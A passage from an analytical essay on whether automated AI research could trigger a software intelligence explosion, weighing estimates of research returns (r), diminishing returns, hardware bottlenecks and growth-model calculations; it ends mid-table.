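Suppose human-only progress is exponential because the research workforce grows steadily. To follow the same curve ten times as fast, the AI workforce has to start out larger and also grow ten times as fast as the human one did, because it reaches the harder problems ten times as fast. On fixed hardware, the AI workforce grows fast enough only if r is at least 1. With r at 0.67 and λ at 1, the growth rate halves every two doublings, so a tenfold speed-up would fall to fivefold after two doublings and to 2.5-fold after four.

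If r is below 1, AI companies can keep up the tenfold speed only by adding hardware. Ord uses the example to show how dangerous a speed-up alone could be, not that it would last.

### Research labour after a hundredfold slowdown

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the speed-up is robust, because even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, the total research labour of people and AI systems would still grow much faster than before.

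The argument starts from the trends of the mid-2020s. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were reducing the computation needed for a given performance roughly threefold a year. Together, these trends increased "effective training compute" more than tenfold a year. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability fell about tenfold a year, and the amount of hardware for running AI systems grew 2.5-fold a year. If companies used all of these gains to run more AI researchers of the same ability, their number could grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

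Growth of 25-fold a year is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate of 4%. A hundredth of that increase is 24%, still six times the human rate. The claim is correct if we count this way.

But percentages per year are a poor way to compare growth rates this far apart. Growing 25-fold a year means doubling about every 2.6 months. If each doubling took a hundred times as long, the number of AI researchers would double every 21.5 years, or grow 3.3% a year, which is slower than the human rate. Dividing the annual percentage by a hundred is also a natural way to understand a hundredfold slowdown, but it gives the opposite answer.

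The popular essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* quotes the hundredfold claim and predicts an explosion of growth and technology even if AI progress slows considerably. The same trends allow for a considerable slowdown, but not a hundredfold one.

How much room diminishing returns leave for an intelligence explosion depends on how much research labour the explosion requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly want to show that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They apply the growth model to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues. These values make r about 0.3, which means returns diminish steeply.

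To make technology advance ten times as fast for a decade, research labour first has to jump about 21-fold rather than tenfold, because researchers working in parallel waste some of their effort. It then has to grow ten times as fast as usual, because further advances keep getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it has to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

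Growth of 24% a year would bring less than a ninefold increase over a decade, so the main conclusion would not hold by either measure if progress slowed a hundredfold. It could hold if progress slowed four- to fivefold, from 4.6 doublings a year to about one.

A newsletter post about *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the safer claim that, even at half the rate of improvement, AI systems could overtake all human researchers and then increase their research labour another millionfold within a decade. Half of 4.6 doublings a year is still almost fivefold annual growth, which compounds to nearly ten-millionfold over ten years, so this claim holds whichever way we count.

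All of these figures leave out the experiments, equipment and physical work that research needs in addition to thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly enough to make up for slower ones, and that abundant AI labour would design far better experiments. In a footnote, however, they try a model in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research labour. A ten-million-fold increase in labour then speeds up progress about 13-fold, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear, especially if ideas do get harder to find. The logarithmic model is hard to dismiss because some experiments take a long time.

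### How much of the growth comes from hardware

Buying more chips, both for larger training runs and for running AI systems, accounts for over two-thirds of the doublings in the 25-fold annual growth. Better algorithms account for the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use. Anthropic informally estimated that these added another threefold gain a year. If we include them, software accounts for nearly half of the doublings.

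A burst that lasts a few months leaves little time to build chip factories or data centres, so software would have to provide almost all the growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a conservative scenario for the decade after AI systems match human researchers. In it, training runs stop getting larger, but software efficiency improves 10,000-fold and the hardware for running AI systems grows 1,000-fold, so research labour grows ten-million-fold. They calculate that this would bring more technological progress than three centuries at the usual pace.

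An online summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims more than this scenario shows. It says a century of progress in a decade is likely even if computing power stops growing completely. Without the thousandfold growth in hardware, research labour would still grow 10,000-fold, well above the 600-fold growth the claim requires. So the claim could be right, but only if software efficiency improves that much on a fixed stock of hardware.

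MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a 10,000-fold improvement assumes that a past trend continues at a somewhat lower rate, about 2.5-fold a year. It isn't derived from a model of how hard AI research gets. The growth model shows how much hardware helps to sustain such a trend. In the conservative scenario, hardware doubles once a year and software efficiency doubles 1.3 times a year, so AI research labour doubles 2.3 times a year. Turning 2.3 doublings of labour into 1.3 doublings of efficiency requires an r of only about 0.57, compared with 1 on fixed hardware.

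A large initial speed-up could partly make up for lower returns. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.67, ten doublings take about six years, so software alone could supply a thousandfold increase in labour within the decade. With the same r, ten doublings take about fifty years if the first takes eight months.

### Difficulty depends on distance, not time

The main objection to relying on a short burst is that, in the growth model, progress gets harder as software efficiency rises, no matter how long the rise takes. Ten doublings in a month use up the same easy ideas as ten doublings in a decade, so a faster explosion reaches diminishing returns sooner.

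If λ is 1, the total research needed to get from one level of efficiency to another is the same at any speed, so finishing in a month means all of it has to be done within the month. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the last. With r at 2, ten doublings take about 75 times as much research as the first. With r at 1 they take 1,023 times as much, and with r at 0.67 nearly 18,000 times.

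If λ is below 1, doing the same research faster takes more labour in total. With λ at 0.75, doing a decade's research in a month, 120 times faster, takes about 590 times as many researchers and so about five times as much labour in total. This penalty may be smaller for AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers arises because later recruits are less able. Copies of a good AI researcher would be equally able, although they might share the same blind spots.

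So a burst can avoid serious trouble from diminishing returns only if it needs few doublings or if the returns diminish slowly.

A few doublings can be enough to produce a century of technology in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse take normal technological progress to be about 1.25% a year, which compounds to a 3.5-fold improvement over a century, or less than two doublings. Diminishing returns are steep, but progress doesn't have to go very far, and the research labour comes from AI systems rather than from the technology it improves. Diminishing returns are still a difficulty at the earlier step, the AI research that has to supply at least 600 times as much labour.

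### How much progress counts as enough

Some feedback loops are clearly too weak to matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Xerox 914, a photocopier introduced in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's researchers design better photocopiers, but this did not lead to explosive progress in photocopying.

They also describe how AI research might fizzle. The first generation of AI researchers builds a second that performs twice as well, the second manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on. If the percentage gain halved each time, as in Chalmers's example, the total improvement would never exceed 4.8-fold. A software efficiency improvement of that size equals about a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace.

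A year and a half of software progress can matter a great deal. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Within 18 months, the best AI systems outscored experts with doctoral-level training. One of these systems, DeepSeek's r1, reportedly took about a quarter as much computation to train as GPT-4, so larger training runs can't explain the improvement. At the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse give, 18 months of better algorithms increase efficiency fivefold, or 27-fold with the informal estimate for later improvements, which is between two and five doublings.

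This is probably the best evidence that a short burst of progress can be enough. However, GPQA consists of short questions with known answers, and systems like r1 spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer. Two to five doublings beyond the human level might bring smaller gains, because there would be fewer human examples to learn from.

The table compares how much progress each conclusion requires. For the earlier pace of software progress, it uses Epoch's estimate of one doubling every eight months, except in the GPQA example, which uses the rates above.

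| What has to happen | Gain required | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress comparable to the 18 months after GPT-4 | 5- to 27-fold in software efficiency | 2.4 to 4.8 |
| A three-month lead grows to 30 months of software progress | 13-fold in software efficiency | 3.8 |
| A century of technological progress in a decade | At least 600-fold in research labour | At least 9.2 |
| AI systems become a thousand times as intelligent as people | 1,000-fold in intelligence | 10 |
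| A decade of software progress in one year | 33,000-fold in software efficiency | 15 |

The rows measure different things, and doubling software efficiency is not the same as doubling intelligence. Still, the burst view is most convincing in the top two rows. With r at 0.67 and λ at 1, the fourth doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the first, so diminishing returns are noticeable by then. But if the first doubling took less than a month, a leading company could still gain a dangerous advantage within half a year.

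Ord's decade of progress in a year requires 15 doublings for software, more than most of the other conclusions need, although it looks modest because it changes only the curve's speed. With the same returns, the fifteenth doubling would take 128 times as long as the first. A tenfold speed-up that lasts a few months may therefore be possible even if r is well below 1, but one that lasts a full year on fixed hardware needs much better returns.

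## The view that feedback outweighs diminishing returns

Some people expect returns to be high enough to sustain rapid progress for a year or longer on fixed hardware. They think r is above 1, so the growing AI workforce more than makes up for diminishing returns and progress accelerates. If they are right, the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it finishing before diminishing returns matter.

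This view doesn't require growth to reach infinity. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a neglected class of growth curves that rise faster than exponentially but never become vertical. Supporting the view requires evidence about r, which researchers have tried to get from the history of AI software.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In 2013, Yudkowsky illustrated his question about the returns to self-improvement with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, which split further atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor, this average reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

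The reaction in the pile grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear with a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006 each round, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same small margin above the threshold could therefore have led to a safe experiment or a catastrophe, depending on how long each round took.

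In Yudkowsky's pessimistic case, millions of AI systems as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one would. In a middle case, AI gradually speeds up world economic growth. He defends the explosive case partly by pointing to human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If natural selection could keep improving brains without exponentially more effort, perhaps AI researchers can keep improving AI. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it gives little evidence of how quickly AI researchers would run out of easy ideas.

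The comparison with a nuclear pile is also fairly loose, because the reaction in a pile that stays above its threshold grows exponentially, while r above 1 means faster-than-exponential growth. But Yudkowsky wanted people to state their assumptions about returns precisely enough to check them against history, and the later work on r does roughly that.

### Software trends and the growth of research

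In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought made the best-known attempt to estimate r. They could use past trends instead of waiting for full automation because r already describes human research.

The argument starts with the speed of software progress. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. OpenAI found doubling times of four to six months for translation and four months for the board game Go, but these estimates came from rougher analyses of shorter periods.

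Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to language models. Epoch estimates that the efficiency of training them doubles every eight months. The cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months after late 2021, although cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of that fall. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two, assuming that efficiency doubles about every six months for both training and running AI systems.

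The comparison with research effort relied mainly on work at Epoch by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who published their methods in 2024. They used the number of researchers in a field as a proxy for effort. Their central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.6 for how much data game-playing AI systems need in order to learn, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

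Chess deserves more attention than it usually gets because engine ratings go back decades, letting researchers follow progress over time. In most other fields, they have only an average growth rate. Tadepalli gives the chess estimate as 0.83 and reconstructs a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from its standard error, so one of the best-measured fields has a central estimate below the threshold. Chess engines are very different from language models, but so are most of the programs behind the higher estimates.

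Eth and Davidson also made a cruder estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they warn that the assumptions are questionable.

They then adjusted the estimates upwards for two reasons. Better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning a model after its main training run or making it run faster, which might double r. Software research also gives AI systems entirely new abilities, which efficiency measurements don't capture, and this might double r again. With these adjustments, their best guess for r was between 1 and 4.

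Finally, they allowed for fixed hardware. In the past, researchers kept getting bigger computers, and each increase in scale let them discover algorithms they could not have tried before. With fixed hardware, researchers would run out of these new algorithms, and the computing power available for experiments would not grow. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

The upward adjustments seem to go in the right direction, because the researchers in the data produced those gains too. But they are judgements rather than measurements, and together they can multiply r by four. If we leave them out and keep the halving for fixed hardware, the estimate for image recognition falls to 0.7.

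Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall, because research can't improve software that has reached its physical limits. They see no reason why those limits should be just above the human level, since humans are probably merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, before human researchers have used up the ideas that keep r high.

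They conclude that an accelerating explosion is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days. Even if r is 0.7, they calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### Two kinds of improvement

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research labour as a set of different tasks instead of a single stock. This avoids the implication that enough first-year students could do the work of a brilliant researcher. Running more copies of an AI system doesn't help with a task it cannot do at all.

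AI progress feeds back into research through two channels. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of hardware yields on those tasks. When only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, which holds up the research. When only capability improves, the same hardware supplies no more AI labour than before, and that labour has to cover more and more tasks.

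The model therefore has a separate return for each channel, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. In the long run, the lower return determines how fast growth speeds up or slows down.

The efficiency return is the closest counterpart to r. It equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli puts these continuously compounded rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, or roughly 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold annual growth. This gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

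The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. To turn this into a share of research, Tadepalli needs to know how much work consists of long tasks, which leads to the formula:

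capability return = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, 1.93 a year, and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli puts s, the share of horizon growth due to software rather than larger training runs, at 0.46. k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At the baseline value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. These values give a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

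The capability return looks comfortably above 1, but the estimates of k and σ are both weak. Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 METR tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. There is no direct estimate of σ, so Tadepalli uses a value from a model of economic growth. If σ were zero, meaning that progress on one task could never make up for a lack of progress on another, the capability return would fall to about 1.35. With both changes, it would be about 0.5.

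To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the baseline, and the median efficiency return was 1.07. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency was below 1 in 37%, and only capability was in 7%. Efficiency was lower than capability in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the more likely bottleneck.

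Human-only tasks never quite disappear in this model, and Tadepalli says that full automation would need a different model. After full automation, no human tasks would hold up research, so efficiency would matter even more. If AI systems became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency. It therefore leaves out one of the main advantages AI researchers might have beyond their numbers.

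### Intervals that include the threshold

The table compares the main estimates, though their ranges are not all of the same kind. Most of the estimates are based on human research done with growing amounts of hardware.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, before allowing for fixed hardware | Several fields, plus judgement | None given | 1 to 4 |
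| Eth and Davidson, with fixed hardware | The same, plus further judgement | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency return | Language models and image recognition | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Thomas Houlden and Davidson made their estimate for a Forethought simulation of how fast and large an intelligence explosion would be. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates are also from 2025, and Tadepalli lists both sets for comparison.

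Most of the central estimates are above 1, which counts against treating a slowdown as the obvious default. But the estimates could share the same mistakes, because several are based on image recognition and all use similar growth models and similar ways of counting research effort.

The ranges are also very wide. If the first doubling takes a month and researchers working in parallel don't slow each other down, ten doublings take less than three months at the top of Tadepalli's range for efficiency and about 300 years at the bottom. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of 1.07 gives little reason to think r is above 1 rather than below it.

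The 49% figure doesn't settle the question either. Tadepalli says it is the share of simulations in which the conditions hold, not the probability of an explosion. Different but equally reasonable input ranges would have produced a different percentage.

For a short explosion, though, whether r is just above or just below 1 makes only a modest difference, because the time needed for the first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, doesn't change sharply at that threshold. The median of the lower return in Tadepalli's simulations was 0.99. At that value, ten doublings take 10.3 months in the example above, compared with 8.2 months at 1.07. We most need to know whether r is *far* below 1, and current estimates don't rule that out.

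### Who counts as a researcher

Since r is a ratio, an error in measuring research effort changes r as much as an error in measuring progress. Researchers usually measure effort by counting people or papers, and the result depends heavily on which ones they count.

Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 comes from staff growth at leading AI companies since late 2022. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 2.3-fold a year. But research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same rate of efficiency progress by this slower growth gives an r of about 4.4 instead of 1.07.

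Neither count is clearly right. AI companies use ideas from universities and from each other, so counting only their own staff overstates how fast total research effort has grown and makes r too low. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections" that came from image recognition. But most people in the wider sector aren't working on anything that improves the leading AI systems, so counting all of them could hide a rapid increase in the relevant effort and make r too high.

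Headcount also doesn't account for differences in ability. If companies hired their best researchers first, effort grew more slowly than the number of employees, and the true r is higher than the estimates. If the field's success attracted more talented people over time, the true r is lower.

A newer problem is that AI systems now do some of the research. Tadepalli assumes they did only a small share of it during the period the estimates cover. That was reasonable for the early years, but AI systems now write most of the approved code at Anthropic. Future estimates that count only people's work will miss a growing part of the effort and so overstate the returns to AI software research.

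The periods don't match well either. Tadepalli measures staff growth since late 2022, the falling cost of running AI systems from April 2024 to November 2025, and some of the other efficiency trends from 2012. The method also assumes that effort and software efficiency both grew at steady rates, but growth during an intelligence explosion would be very far from steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, lists measuring returns outside steady growth as an open problem.

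### Why earlier estimates may be too low

Researchers disagree at least as much about how fast software has improved. An analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's, collects estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year. Most of these estimates come from comparing published models, often with only a handful of models at each level of ability.

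The author, who worked on some of these estimates, now guesses that software progress cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Earlier estimates of r for language models assumed about threefold progress a year. They largely left out improvements from post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers teach a model skills such as reasoning and following instructions.

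This correction roughly doubles r, because r depends on the number of doublings, and tenfold growth contains only about 2.1 times as many doublings as threefold growth. Epoch AI's estimate that r should rise "several-fold" therefore seems too high, but doubling r is still enough to move most of the central estimates well above 1.

With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, tenfold progress a year gives an r of about 2.7 (80% interval 0.8 to 4.5). This is the strongest evidence that feedback outweighs diminishing returns, but it depends on a best guess that the author says might change from day to day. This evidence also concerns the cost of training, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them.

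Estimates of progress could also be too high. One common statistical method assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill argues that dropping this assumption could reduce one published estimate of the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. If a correction that large applied to threefold annual progress, r would fall to about 0.14 using Tadepalli's staff figures, and the explosion would barely begin.

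### Why they may be too high

Even a perfect measurement of software progress might overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so their measured benefit grows as companies buy more hardware, even if nobody discovers anything new.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining old types of language model with and without particular innovations. According to Epoch AI's analysis, they found that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the largest training runs gives an advantage in the thousands.

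Most of the total came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. According to Tadepalli, the study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it does not depend on scale, which is a rate of 0.09 a year. If that were the right measure of progress, r would be about 0.1.

That would be far too pessimistic. Tadepalli gives this figure only a sixth of the weight in the efficiency estimate, and it shouldn't be relied on alone, because a company that discovered the Transformer today could use it in its largest training runs and get the whole benefit at once. New discoveries would still be valuable on fixed hardware, even though old ones would stop becoming more valuable. The study shows that a few lucky discoveries and a lot of extra hardware can look like a long series of research successes.

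The study's evidence is also limited. The experiments used very small training runs, and the conclusions about large ones extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. The study did not measure gains from post-training, and it relied on other work for its estimate of the gains from better data.

Researchers may also need large experiments to find the improvements that matter most. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that his team at the University of Chicago found that, roughly, the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most computation to find and test. If this holds in general, a company with fixed hardware would have trouble finding the kinds of discoveries that made past progress look so fast.

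Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. AI companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with examples written by other AI systems. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Epoch AI's analysis cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation.

A gain like this is hard to repeat indefinitely. It makes existing abilities cheaper, which would help a company run more AI researchers, but the small model needs a better teacher before it can learn anything new. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on training data, much of it from outside suppliers whose workers don't appear in the companies' staff counts. If their work produced much of the progress, research effort grew faster than the estimates assume, and r is lower.

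It is unclear whether needing data would hold back AI researchers. They might be very good at checking data and designing practice problems, and they could do both without much new hardware. They would have more trouble if the best data had to come from human experts or real-world experience.

The analysis concludes from these points that an explosion is less likely than it previously seemed, but does not rule one out. It puts the probability of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year at around 15%. That is nearly 17 doublings, or slightly more than a decade of progress at Epoch's older estimate of one doubling every eight months.

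### Hardware as a missing input

Most estimates of r attribute all software progress to researchers. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and it has grown even faster than their numbers. Ho and Whitfill therefore combine staff and computing power into one measure of research input. In the figures Tadepalli takes from them, computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending and grew 3.7-fold a year. Combined research input grew at a rate of 1.15 a year, compared with 0.85 for staff alone.

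With software improving threefold a year, including hardware in the historical data lowers r only moderately, to about 0.96. Hardware matters much more after full automation, when AI labour grows quickly but the hardware for experiments stays the same.

If each input contributes to research in proportion to its share of spending, a 1% increase in AI labour raises total research input by only a third of a per cent. The feedback loop then needs an r of at least 3, rather than 1, to sustain itself on fixed hardware.

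This puts all of the central estimates below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63, and their estimate of 1.26 for image recognition falls to 0.42. Even tenfold software progress a year, which gives an r of 2.0 with the combined input, yields 0.67. The upper end of the range for language models is still slightly above the threshold, at 1.07.

This is probably the most serious criticism of the view that r is above 1, because it reverses the conclusion even if the historical estimates are right. Eth and Davidson made a similar correction when they halved their range, but they had no formula for it. The factor of three comes from one way of combining labour and hardware, not from measurement. The right factor could be smaller or much larger, depending on how well AI labour can make up for missing experiments.

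The calculation also assumes that AI improves only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues cited in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats AI as one sector of an economy whose sectors improve each other. AI researchers could design better chips, which would allow more experiments. Progress might then accelerate even if software alone would slow down. However, feedback that depends on new chip factories contributes little to an explosion expected to end within months. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the conditions for acceleration with economic feedback also still need to be estimated.

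### Experiments on the returns

Better statistics alone probably can't resolve these disagreements, because staff, hardware, training data and software all grew together in the historical data. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments, which could change one of these inputs while holding the others fixed.

Researchers could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data to find out how much progress comes from data. An AI company could measure how much hardware limits discovery by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they find. If teams with a tenth of the computing power made almost as many useful discoveries, dividing r by three would seem much too large a reduction. Researchers could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they often do, AI researchers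 could learn a lot from small experiments.

Epoch AI suggests repeating the experiments on individual innovations with larger training runs and measuring progress in post-training, where there is very little public data. Tadepalli's simulations indicate that the speed of efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns are above 1, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

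The most informative experiments need training runs close to the largest ever done, so only a few companies could run them, and those companies have commercial reasons to keep the results secret. Experiments with randomly chosen budgets would also measure how well *human* researchers cope with scarce hardware. A huge workforce of AI researchers might get more out of the same machines, because it could plan and analyse each experiment far more carefully than any human team has time to.

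## How far progress gets before it slows down

If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware starts slowing down as soon as AI systems take over the research, but it could still go a long way while it is fast. How far depends on the initial speed of progress and on the slowdown exponent d = β − λ, which is positive whenever r is below 1. We can use the growth model to calculate this for any assumptions we choose. The numbers in the next three subsections illustrate how the model behaves and are not a published forecast.

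### Solving the model for r below 1

Let g be the growth rate of software efficiency just after full automation. As software improves, the growth rate falls:

growth rate = g·(A/A(0))^(−d)

When the growth rate falls in this way, A^d rises by the same amount every month. Software efficiency at time t is therefore:

A(t) = A(0)·(1 + d·g·t)^(1/d)

By then the growth rate has dropped to g/(1 + d·g·t).

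This curve is almost exponential at first. After a time of 0.1/(d·g), the growth rate is only 9% below where it started, and software has doubled 95% as many times as it would have with no slowdown. So the claim that progress would be exponential at first is roughly right even when r is below 1, provided that "at first" means a time much shorter than 1/(d·g).

When t reaches 1/(d·g), the growth rate has halved and software efficiency has grown 2^(1/d)-fold. This gain doesn't depend on g, so a faster start only makes the slowdown come sooner.

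### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that software efficiency tripled every year before full automation. Several estimates of r that allow for fixed hardware are close to 0.7, while r is about 0.3 for technology as a whole. If r is 0.7, d is 0.21 and each doubling takes 16% longer than the last. If r is 0.3, d is 1.17 and each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last.

The table combines these two values with two initial speed-ups. "Old pace" means the pace of software progress just before full automation, and all the years are years of progress at that pace.

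| Initial speed-up (s) | r | Software progress in the first year | Time until progress is back at its old pace | Software progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 5.1 years | 3.8 years | 9.8 years |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.0 years | 8.4 months | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 years | 4.7 months | 0.5 years |

In the top row, the growth rate halves after about 155 days, when software is 25 times as efficient as at the start. That is almost three years of software progress in five months. Most definitions would count this as an intelligence explosion, even though r is below 1 and the growth rate falls throughout.

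With r at 0.3 and the same tenfold start, the growth rate halves after 28 days, before software has doubled once, so the claim that a short explosion ends before diminishing returns matter is false in this case.

In the bottom row, full automation with a twofold initial speed-up produces no more software progress in a year than the old pace would have. Progress is faster than the old pace for nearly five months and then slower, because the old pace relied on a growing supply of researchers and hardware, while in the model the hardware never grows. A real company would presumably keep buying chips and so do better.

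A bigger initial speed-up helps less than one might expect, because the extra speed mostly goes into reaching the hard problems earlier. With an initial speed-up of s = 100, the first year brings 13.6 years of software progress if r is 0.7, but only 3.8 years if r is 0.3.

The results also depend on λ and on how fast software was improving beforehand. If r is 0.7 and s is 10, the first year brings 3.7 years of progress with λ at 1 and 6.2 years with λ at 0.3, because the same r then implies a different d. If software efficiency had been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, the first year would bring 3.6 years of progress instead of 5.1. The absolute gain would be much larger, but it would equal fewer years of progress because each of those years would represent a bigger improvement and use up more of the easy ideas.

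### The average speed of a burst

Suppose we count a burst as over when progress is back at its old pace. With g₀ as the growth rate before automation, the burst lasts (s − 1)/(s·d·g₀) years and brings ln(s)/(d·g₀) years of software progress. Dividing the second by the first gives its average speed, as a multiple of the old pace:

average speed = s·ln(s)/(s − 1)

The exponent d cancels out, so a burst that starts at ten times the old pace averages about 2.6 times the old pace whether returns diminish gently or steeply. Bursts are shorter when returns diminish more steeply. Of the two bursts in the table with s at 10, the one with gentler diminishing returns lasts almost four years and the other lasts about eight months.

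The average is also surprisingly low, at 1.4 for a twofold start, 3.6 for a 32-fold start and only 4.7 for a hundredfold start. This is because progress is already slow for most of the burst. In the top row of the table, the first 155 days make up a ninth of the burst but bring 30% of its progress.

An argument for a dramatic explosion should therefore focus on the early part of the burst rather than the whole. Until the growth rate has halved, progress averages 0.69 times its initial speed, again whatever d is. If progress starts at ten times the old pace, it averages nearly seven times that pace over this period. If r is below 1, the important question is whether its value makes this fast period last for weeks or for many months.

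### If research runs out of hardware

The slowdown is steeper if AI labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* shows that hardware then caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Growth can then be faster than exponential only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. If they did, progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

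If the AI workforce can no longer add to research effort, nothing in the growth model offsets fishing out, and the slowdown exponent becomes β rather than β − λ. Suppose this happens immediately, but the tenfold initial speed-up is somehow still possible. If r is 0.7, the first year then brings 2.8 years of software progress instead of 5.1. If r is 2, which would otherwise mean acceleration, it brings 4.8 years.

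This bottleneck would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but a substantial burst could still happen. It would probably also make the initial speed-up smaller, which could matter more than its effect on d.

Some formal results are of little use for predicting the next year or two because they concern self-sustaining acceleration rather than bursts. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion by how the growth rate behaves as the level of technology goes to infinity, in order to exclude temporary rises. This definition excludes all the bursts in the worked example, and it would also exclude an acceleration that multiplied software efficiency a trillionfold and then stopped.

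### Forethought's simulation

The best-known attempt to estimate the size of a real explosion is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ran many simulations of software progress after full automation, each time drawing four inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible. They held hardware constant.

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
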